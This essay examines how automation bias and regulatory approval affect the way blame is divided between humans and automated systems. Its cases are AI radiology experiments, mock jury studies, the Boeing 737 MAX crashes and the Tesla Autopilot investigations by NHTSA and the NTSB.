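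*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo et al., 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 658 of 982 American adults (67%) called FDA approval fairly or very important for an AI tool that detects diabetic eye disease. People who were more comfortable with the tool tended to attach more importance to approval, although the researchers had suggested that they might feel less need for a regulator. The survey shows what people want before they use a system, but not how they would explain a failure.

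### How automation bias can hide a fault

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) demonstrated both in a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Users make an error of omission when they miss a problem because they were relying on the system to alert them and it didn't. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation from the system even though other reliable information contradicts it. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants with no aid.

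A radiologist makes an error of omission by overlooking a bleed because the AI raised no alert, and an error of commission by diagnosing a bleed that isn't there because the AI flagged one.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) measured how wrong advice affects specialists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

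When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the very experienced 46%. Some of these readings would have been wrong without any advice, so automation bias may not explain the whole drop. The researchers did not compare an approved system with an unapproved one.

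These results suggest how automation bias could hide a fault. Suppose a hospital's system makes 100 mistakes of this kind. Radiologists like the least experienced ones in the experiment would get about 20 of those cases right, and they could report the system's error only in those cases, because they have no reason to complain about an output they accept. If a patient's cancer is discovered a year later, the investigator finds a report signed by a radiologist. Unless the hospital saved the system's suggestion, the record shows only a human error.

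The effect could also reinforce itself, because fewer reports make the system's safety record look better, and a regulator or investigator may treat that record as further support for the approval. Before counting an absence of complaints as evidence, an investigator should ask how users would have discovered a mistake. If they routinely agree with the system, its mistakes would have to be revealed some other way, such as by a later biopsy or a second reader who does not see the AI's output.

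Users may be more sceptical at work than in an experiment. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool for finding brain bleeds, found that 51% trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two (3%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 18% thought that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. If these answers reflect what radiologists do, errors of commission should be uncommon with this tool. The same may not be true of errors of omission. When a radiologist and the tool both miss a bleed, nothing reveals the mistake, and half the group said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them.

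It is less clear whether approval makes automation bias worse. The patients who wanted fewer second opinions about an approved device are one sign that it might. Another comes from OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to the summary, people who believed the system was certified trusted it more before using it (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Once they had used the system, its reliability mattered far more than the certificate. Certification also helped users of an unreliable system accept its correct advice, which is the opposite of harmful reliance. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that a certificate matters most before people have seen how the system performs. That could be a problem with rare faults, because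 a user may work with a system for years without seeing one.

### Mock juries and missed diagnoses

If a radiologist and an AI system both examine a scan and the patient comes to harm, a jury may have to decide whether the radiologist was negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment in which Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at the university, and colleagues tested how people would decide. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found or missed the abnormality, and participants either were or were not told how often it made mistakes.

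In a 2026 follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team gave 282 people a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist saw none. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and saw no bleed either time. The table shows the results for the brain bleed in both experiments.

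| Experiment | What the participants read | Found the radiologist liable |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | 56% |
| 2025 | AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| 2025 | AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | 34.0% |
| 2025 | AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| 2026 | AI found the bleed, one reading | 74.7% |
| 2026 | AI found the bleed, two readings | 52.9% |

A correct AI considerably increased the blame on the radiologist, while an AI that made the same mistake reduced it only a little. Bernstein thinks people tend to regard AI as magic that "gets everything perfect". Another, more reasonable explanation is that a radiologist who ignores a correct alert has had a warning that a radiologist without AI never received. But ignoring an alert is less serious when many alerts are false, and the radiologists in the survey complained of too many false alerts. Jurors who don't know the false alert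 rate may therefore judge too harshly, because the alert in the case before them was right.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors its false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong) reduced the proportion who held the radiologist liable from 50% to 34%. Jurors might have been reminded that AI is fallible, as Bernstein suggests. They might also have inferred that the scan was hard to read. If a system that seldom misses a bleed missed this one, perhaps a competent radiologist would have missed it too.

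The follow-up shows that jurors care about procedure. A first reading without AI reduced the share who held the radiologist liable by 22 points, even though the AI's output, the radiologist's conclusion and the injury were the same in both versions. This makes some sense if jurors were judging duty of care, because a doctor who reads a scan twice has been more careful, but none if they were judging cause, since the radiologist missed the bleed either way. Bernstein's team also expects double reading to reduce automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not test whether a second reading protects the radiologist when the AI misses the bleed, as AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, points out.

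Neither experiment varied whether the AI had FDA approval, so they do not directly show how approval affects jurors. They do suggest that it could either reduce or increase the blame on a radiologist. If jurors treat approval as a vague sign of a low error rate, they might forgive a radiologist who missed a bleed that an approved system also missed, but be harsher on one who overruled an approved system that was right. Certification anchoring would not predict the reduced blame in the first case.

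The experiments also asked participants to judge only the radiologist. A juror who clears the radiologist might blame the AI or its maker, or might think nobody was negligent. To find out whether blame shifts from the radiologist to the AI or its maker, researchers would have to let participants judge all of them.

Larger studies of a different case support the finding that agreement with AI protects a doctor. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found that American adults were less inclined to hold a doctor liable if the doctor had accepted an AI system's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The final analysis covered 1,202 American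 adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's usual AI system had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

Americans rated a doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose than when the doctor had chosen the same dose against the AI's advice, even though the patient suffered the same harm. The ratings were 5.16 and 4.74 for the nonstandard dose, and 5.45 and 5.03 for the standard dose. Among German physicians, the gap was larger for the nonstandard dose (about 6.1 against 5.3) and too small to distinguish from chance for the standard dose. Among German adults, the difference was clear only for the standard dose.

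This is some evidence that people excuse a user who makes a mistake by following a machine's advice. It also gives doctors a legal incentive to accept the system's recommendations. If they respond to that incentive, they will accept more of its recommendations, including wrong ones, and people will notice fewer of the system's faults.

The researchers told participants to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, so the ratings concern only reasonableness. The experiment did not test how people determine cause, which is an accident investigator's main task.

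### Drivers and automated cars

Experiments on car crashes come closer to testing how people assign blame, because participants judge the human and the machine together. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

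In some cases, only one of the two drivers made a mistake. For example, the main driver was on a safe course, but the second driver intervened and steered into a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the driver who had made the mistake, and it mattered little whether that driver was a human or a machine. In other cases, both drivers made a mistake: the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. When a human and a machine shared the driving in these cases, participants blamed the machine less than the human, whether the machine was the main driver or the second driver.

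Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Their participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash. Automation bias helps to explain why this is unfair. People who supervise a system such as Tesla's Autopilot find it hard to stay alert when it drives well for hours, so a driver's lapse may be partly a result of the car's design.

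Trust can follow the same pattern. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a human adviser worked with an AI assistant on students' course schedules. When the adviser failed to notice an invalid course choice, participants lost much more trust in the adviser than in the assistant, even though every final schedule was correct. This may have been fair, since the adviser had missed the problem.

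Other experiments have found the opposite. Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared crashes by automated cars with crashes by human drivers. People blamed both less when the situation was difficult, but they always blamed the automated cars more. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, studied cars in which a human and automation share control, and also found that people judged the automation more harshly.

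The results disagree partly because participants were comparing different things. Franklin and colleagues compared an automated car with a human driver in a separate crash, so the automated car had no human driver to blame. In Awad's cases with two mistakes, a human driver was present and could have saved the pedestrian. People may hold machines to a high standard in general but still blame a human who could have intervened. Participants may also find it easier to imagine what an attentive driver would have done than what a better program would have.

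Blame also depends on how clearly the story identifies the machine's mistake. When Awad's participants read that the machine alone had erred, they blamed it as readily as they blamed a human. When both had erred, they tended to blame the person more. Most real investigations begin with less information than these stories provided. Investigators may find the driver's phone on the floor of the car, but they have to search the logs for any software fault. An experiment that states both mistakes plainly could therefore underestimate how often investigators overlook the machine's.

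Liu and Du's results suggest that "people blame the human when a human is present" is too simple a rule. The wording of the question, the country and the severity of the mistake could all affect whom people blame, and researchers have not varied them together. Nearly all of these participants were also members of the public. In MacLean and Dror's study, professionals leaned further towards human error than students did, so results from the public might understate how far investigators of workplace accidents lean that way.

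People can be harsher on an automated car than on a human driver, and more lenient towards it when a supervisor also failed, so bias does not always favour the machine. Certification anchoring is a narrower claim, and it could hold in both situations. Approval might reduce the blame on a car that people would otherwise blame too much, which would make their judgement more accurate. When the car and the driver both make mistakes, people already tend to put too much of the blame on the driver, so the same reduction would make the error worse.

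Awad and colleagues concluded from their results that if juries blame the machine less whenever a driver has also erred, lawsuits will put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their cars, and national safety rules may have to supply that pressure. Prior approval is one way to enforce such rules, and it could prevent many faults that lawsuits would leave in place. But if approval also makes juries readier to blame the driver, manufacturers would face even less pressure to fix the faults that approval missed.

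## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents was conventional automation rather than AI, but the case is useful because the order of events is clear. A regulator certified the aircraft, one crashed, and officials formed a view of the cause and let the others keep flying until a second crashed in a similar way.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

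### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

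The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reviewed the certification at the FAA's request. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), points out that certification of a modified aircraft concentrates on what has changed and what the changes affect. Boeing had not changed the sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so this kind of certification could easily miss the danger of combining the two.

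Boeing also changed MCAS during certification. It first designed the system for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds in 2016. Boeing's pilots rechecked the hazard in a simulator, but the company did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures, so the approval rested partly on an analysis of the earlier version.

### What certification assumed about pilots

Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would notice the problem and correct it promptly. FAA guidance on test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seem to treat these four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds. A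 pilot should have been able to overcome that much movement, but in ten seconds MCAS would move the stabiliser two and a half times as far.

The reviewers found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time comes from decades ago, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. A NASA study of airline pilots found much longer reaction times, even when the pilots expected a problem. The guidance was also meant for test pilots, who know which failure is coming.

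Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record that it had told the FAA.

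Boeing's simulator tests also left out most of what pilots would see and hear. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. In three real flights, the sensor's false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to deal with all of this at once. The table draws on the NTSB's account, which relies on the preliminary accident reports.

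| Flight | Difference between sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the aircraft's previous flight | About 20° | Countered several nose-down movements, then used the cutout switches and adjusted the stabiliser by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Countered the first movement partly, used the cutout switches, then apparently switched the motor back on | Crashed |

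The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely went through several activations before using the cutout switches.

### When pilot error is a failed assumption

The pilots of both lost aircraft failed to respond as the procedure required, but whether this explains the accidents depends on how other crews would have responded. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, that MCAS and a trained pilot were both parts of the system and were certified as working together. If so, a normal crew's failure to save the aircraft is evidence that the certified system doesn't work.

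Suppose 100 ordinary airline crews unexpectedly faced the same faulty sensor and alerts. If only one crashed, it would be reasonable to attribute much of the accident to that crew. If 40 crashed, a different crew might well have crashed too, and "pilot error" would in effect be a finding that the certification assumption was false. Boeing's tests left out the alerts, so they could not distinguish these possibilities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were representative of airline pilots.

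In December 2018 the FAA estimated the risk of further crashes on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. By then two crews had faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. The probability of one crash in two such flights is about 2% if the true failure rate is 1% and 50% if the rate is 50%, so the record at that point was about 25 times more probable under the higher rate. After the Ethiopian crash, the record was two crashes in three such flights, which has a probability of about 3 in 10,000 if the failure rate is 1%.

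The case against the FAA's assumption is weaker than these figures suggest. Officials were studying the fault because of a crash, and other crews might have recovered from it without anyone noticing. The FAA had also sent pilots new instructions, which could have improved their response. But the evidence was strong enough that the FAA should have tested the 1% figure with ordinary crews before relying on it.

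### From October 2018 to March 2019

The House committee's report is the main source for events between the crashes. On 6 November, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. It described the repeated nose-down movements and directed pilots to the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser (a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't). The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave similar instructions and warned that the aircraft could hit the ground.

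Neither document mentioned MCAS, and most pilots had never heard of it. The FAA had named it in a draft of its directive but took the name out. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, explained that the role of MCAS in the accident was still unclear and that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure were different from those of a runaway stabiliser, and that pilots needed training to recognise them. On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS.

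Within ten days of the crash, the FAA had identified a faulty sensor and repeated nose-down commands as a danger. The directive is evidence that officials did not simply trust the certificate and ignore the aircraft, but its immediate remedy depended entirely on pilots. Boeing was also considering software changes, and on 27 November one of its officials told the pilots' union that these would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

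In a risk estimate dated 3 December, the FAA considered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for about 30 years. It predicted that without a change to MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force.

The decision to keep flying looks less reckless if the FAA expected a fix soon. At one crash every two years, the chance of a crash in the next three months would be about 12%. The actual chance should have been lower, because that rate was for 4,800 aircraft and the fleet was still far smaller. But this reasoning relied on an untested 1% failure rate for pilots. If pilots failed ten times as often, the predicted number of crashes would be about ten times as high.

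The Joint Authorities Technical Review later suggested that after a fatal crash, the FAA should set its risk limit at 10% to 25% of the usual level while it waits for a fix. It also warned against relying on new instructions to pilots. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, the FAA had told crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude warning sounded. The warning later sounded on a US airliner with an FAA inspector on board, and the crew did not put on their masks.

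On 17 December Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS. Boeing acknowledged that it had identified false readings from a single sensor as a possible failure but had not included them in its failure analysis. It had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single activation. Boeing concluded that none of this violated the rules.

The FAA began its own review in January. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose 2020 report the House committee cites, this was the agency's first detailed analysis of MCAS and the first time it had a full picture of how the system worked. A draft dated 8 February found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. The FAA never finished the review, which it considered "overtaken by events" after the second crash.

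A design can comply with every rule and still cause a crash, so both reviews may have been right about compliance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review made the same point about complex aircraft, whose systems can interact in more ways than regulations can anticipate. An official who hears that the manufacturer broke no rules may conclude that the design was sound, even though the rules may have been inadequate.

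On 14 February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two senior members of the House committee on the Lion Air crash. According to the committee's report, Bahrami called it a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. That description is hard to reconcile with the FAA's own analysis, which had predicted another crash every two years without a fix.

The second crash came less than a month later, and the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March. In April, Boeing's chief executive was still publicly partly blaming the pilots for not "completely" following procedures.

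When the FAA reviewed the redesigned aircraft, it no longer treated the pilots' response as an adequate safeguard against these faults. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as its first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as its second. By then, Boeing had changed the software so that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once, and would be limited enough for pilots to override it with the control column.

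### Explanations other than bias

Time pressure explains some of the early decisions. The FAA had to send instructions within days, before anyone had finished investigating, and choosing a procedure pilots already knew was sensible. But time pressure is a poor explanation for the February briefing, which came more than three months after the crash.

Boeing also had commercial reasons to play down MCAS. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous model, and it had promoted the MAX as needing no simulator training, so a fault that required such training would have been expensive. Boeing would have had these incentives whether or not it believed the certificate was good evidence, so its conduct is weak evidence about certification anchoring. The FAA sold no aircraft, but a design fault would have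 reflected badly on its own approval, a conflict the NTSB did not have because it neither regulates nor certifies aircraft.

Missing information is a stronger explanation for the FAA's behaviour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had described MCAS in fragments to separate groups within the agency, which made the implications hard for anyone to recognise. There is also no sign that the FAA knew about the test pilot's ten-second response time. An official could have reasoned well from this evidence and still overestimated how safe the design was. By mid-December, though, the FAA had a list from Boeing of what the company had not analysed.

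The airline and crew also made mistakes, and officials were right to consider them. The KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, investigated the Lion Air crash. A summary of its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) describes how Lion Air installed a faulty sensor, the next crew had similar problems in flight, and nobody fixed the fault because the report of those problems was incomplete. The refurbished sensor had an error of 21 degrees, which the installation test did not reveal. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the investigators said that the airline should have grounded the aircraft and found that 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs. They also identified pilot errors, as Creedy reported in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline,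 pilots contributed to tragedy* (2019).

Boeing was partly responsible for some of these failures. An alert should have warned the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which made up less than 20% of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 but did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the crash. If the alert had worked, the crew of the previous flight might have described the fault better to the mechanics.

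The tendency to blame the pilots may also have had nothing to do with certification. In MacLean's experiments, people readily blamed workers even when nobody had mentioned an approval. The best evidence that approval mattered here is an answer Bahrami gave the committee's staff in a December 2019 interview. They asked whether what the FAA had learned after the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor and the lack of a risk assessment for the redesigned MCAS, had raised serious red flags. Bahrami said it had not, because the design philosophy "was based on pilot intervention and action".

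This answer relies on an assumption to dismiss evidence against that same assumption. The FAA had accepted the design because it expected pilots to correct a failure. When a crew did not, the same expectation became a reason not to worry about the design. The investigator in the earlier calculation made a similar mistake by counting the approval twice.

Still, Bahrami was only one official, answering critical questioners a year later, and he may have been defending a decision made for other reasons. The committee's report also needs some caution, because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it after both crashes, when the warning signs were easier to recognise. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

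The usual test for bias is awkward to apply, because an uncertified aircraft would not have been carrying passengers. A better test is to compare the FAA's response with how it would have treated a new application. It would almost certainly have refused to certify a design that it expected to cause a fatal crash every two years. Some difference is reasonable, since grounding a fleet is costly and the FAA could expect a fix. But if officials demanded much stronger evidence to withdraw approval than they would have needed to refuse it, they were probably giving the certificate too much weight. Approval seems to have made the FAA slower to treat the design as dangerous, but it did not stop the agency from recognising that the aircraft had contributed to the first crash.

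### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Investigators can also give a crew's performance too little weight. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's actions. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures then in place.

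The NTSB had already criticised Boeing's assumptions in its 2019 recommendations, so this was not a case of American investigators defending the certificate. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* (2019), the NTSB's chairman stressed that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. Both countries had an interest in the outcome, since Ethiopia owns the airline and Boeing is American.

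The flight data partly support both sides. The crew used the cutout switches, as the FAA's directive instructed, but did so while the nose was still trimmed down. They then had to pull hard on the control column to stay level, and the wheel for moving the stabiliser by hand becomes harder to turn as speed increases. About half a minute before impact, they apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They would have had a much better chance if they had used the electric switches to level the aircraft before cutting out the motor, and had then left it off. That makes the crew's actions a contributing cause, but it doesn't justify the assumption that ordinary pilots would get this right within seconds, with several alarms going off at once.

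## Tesla Autopilot and two US safety agencies

No regulator had approved Tesla's Autopilot before American drivers began using it, so its crashes make a useful comparison with those of the 737 MAX. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, but this certification covered little of Autopilot because many vehicle features fall outside those standards. Manufacturers also decide when to put a new technology on sale. If investigators still attributed Autopilot crashes mainly to drivers, prior approval can't be the only explanation for such findings.

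### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot controlling its steering and speed. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither the driver, Joshua Brown, nor the car braked, and the car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof and killed Brown.

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The truck driver should have given way, and the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel and sounded six chimes. Brown always responded before the second, louder chime, so the warnings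 worked as Tesla intended even though he hardly touched the wheel.

The car did not detect the truck. Tesla had built its emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane. Tesla told drivers in the manual to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins by ramps, but this highway had junctions where other vehicles could cross. Tesla's software already took the type of road into account when capping the car's speed, but it let drivers switch on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

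### A defect inquiry and a crash investigation

NHTSA closed its inquiry on 19 January 2017. It said in its closing report, *Investigation* (2017), that it had identified no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency braking, and no incident in which they had failed to perform as designed. Eight months later, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it had let Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against.

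| | NHTSA | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do these cars have a safety defect? | What caused this crash, and what would prevent another? |
| Powers | Can demand information and order a recall | Can investigate and make recommendations |
| Main evidence | Track tests, records of other Autopilot crashes, crash rates, Tesla's answers about misuse | Data from the car, the road, both drivers' histories, research on attention |
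| The undetected truck | No manufacturer surveyed had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic | Autopilot should not be available on roads it was not designed for |
| Checks on the driver | Acceptable, and stricter since a September 2016 update | Touching the wheel is a poor measure of attention |
| Result | Closed without a recall | Recommended limits on where such systems work and better driver monitoring |

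The agencies agreed that the emergency braking was not designed to detect a truck crossing the road. NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to crossing traffic. It also asked a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed their systems to handle such traffic. The Tesla was therefore normal by industry standards. The NTSB used the same limitation to argue that Autopilot should not have been available on that road.

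Both conclusions can be correct. Suppose a system prevents 100 crashes a year and causes 10. It makes the cars safer overall, but its design is still a cause of those 10 crashes. An agency that can order a recall also has reason to demand stronger evidence than one that can only recommend changes, since a manufacturer may challenge the order in court. An outsider who compared only the two results might suspect NHTSA of bias, even though much of the difference came from its mandate.

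The agencies' different mandates don't fully explain their different conclusions. NHTSA acknowledged that foreseeable misuse can count as a defect if it creates an unreasonable risk, and that manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind". It considered distractions as long as Brown's to be uncommon but foreseeable. It therefore ordered Tesla to explain what misuse the company had expected, and learned that Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's precautions appeared to deal with the risk, while the NTSB concluded that they had not kept Brown engaged.

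The NTSB had the better argument on this point. It had a record of 37 minutes in which the precautions failed, whereas NHTSA relied heavily on Tesla having thought about the problem and tested solutions. Neither one driver's trip nor a company's design process can show how often the precautions fail. NHTSA did have one reason to be more lenient, because Tesla's update after the crash shortened the time a driver could keep both hands off the wheel and locked out drivers who ignored repeated warnings. If the question was whether to recall the cars, it made sense to judge the software they were now running.

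Even the NTSB put the two drivers' mistakes ahead of Autopilot's design. The press simplified this further. The Associated Press story by Lowy (2017) began by saying that Autopilot's design limitations had played a major role, but its headline, *Investigators fault driver in Tesla Autopilot crash*, left them out. The drivers did make serious mistakes, so the emphasis on them doesn't prove bias. Nobody had approved Autopilot, so prior approval did not produce that emphasis.

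### The 40% figure

In its closing report, NHTSA also stated that the crash rate of Tesla vehicles had fallen by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. The agency calculated this from mileage and airbag data that Tesla supplied. It disclosed in footnotes that only about a third of the cars had been driven at all before installation, and that the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on.

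A research firm, Quality Control Systems, sued to obtain the data and published its analysis in 2019. It found that the mileage records of many cars had gaps before Autosteer was installed, which made the earlier crash rate look too high because the gaps left out miles but not crashes. If the records contained only 60% of the miles driven before installation, the crash rate would appear to fall by 40% even if Autosteer had made no difference. Only 5,714 of the 43,781 vehicles had complete records, and their crash rate rose by 59% after installation.

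The 59% rise is weak evidence that Autosteer was dangerous, because it comes from about one car in eight and those cars may have been unusual. But it does show that the original figure could not support a claim that Autosteer prevented crashes. NHTSA had already said in 2018 that it had made only a cursory comparison and had not assessed how well the technology worked.

### When a closed inquiry works like an approval

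NHTSA stated in its report that closing the inquiry "does not constitute a finding" that no defect existed. Many people treated it as a verdict anyway. Dezeen reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it "very positive". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected that the agency had wrongly blamed the driver (*In midnight action NHTSA ends probe of fatal Tesla Florida crash*).

Tesla later used the report to defend Autopilot. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. Tesla stressed publicly that month that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. It added that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%. Tesla was using a closed inquiry into one crash to argue about the cause of another, much as it might have used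 a certificate.

An investigator could reasonably have given the closure some weight as evidence against a fault in the emergency braking, because NHTSA had tested the braking in ordinary rear-end situations and found that it usually worked. But NHTSA had not measured how well drivers stayed alert over months of use, so the closure deserved very little weight in the investigation of a crash that involved inattention.

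In March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB again cited both drivers and Autopilot's design. This time it also cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits.

NHTSA did not open another defect investigation into Autopilot until August 2021. The delay could mean that the agency gave too much weight to its decision to close the earlier investigation, but a small staff or a reluctance to regulate new technology would explain it equally well.

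### The 2023 recall

The new investigation followed a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. Unlike in 2017, NHTSA wanted to know whether Autopilot made drivers' supervision less effective, according to *Investigation* EA22002, the summary that closed the investigation in April 2024.

NHTSA analysed 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Together, these crashes suggest that inattention was a predictable result of the design, even though each looks like driver error when taken alone. Repeated failures by ordinary airline crews would have counted against Boeing's assumptions about pilots in the same way. NHTSA found that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers' attention with a permissive system.

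In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles and sent them a software update with more warnings and controls. It did so without accepting NHTSA's analysis or admitting fault. Tesla had already recalled about 363,000 vehicles in February 2023 because Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced system, could break traffic laws at junctions.

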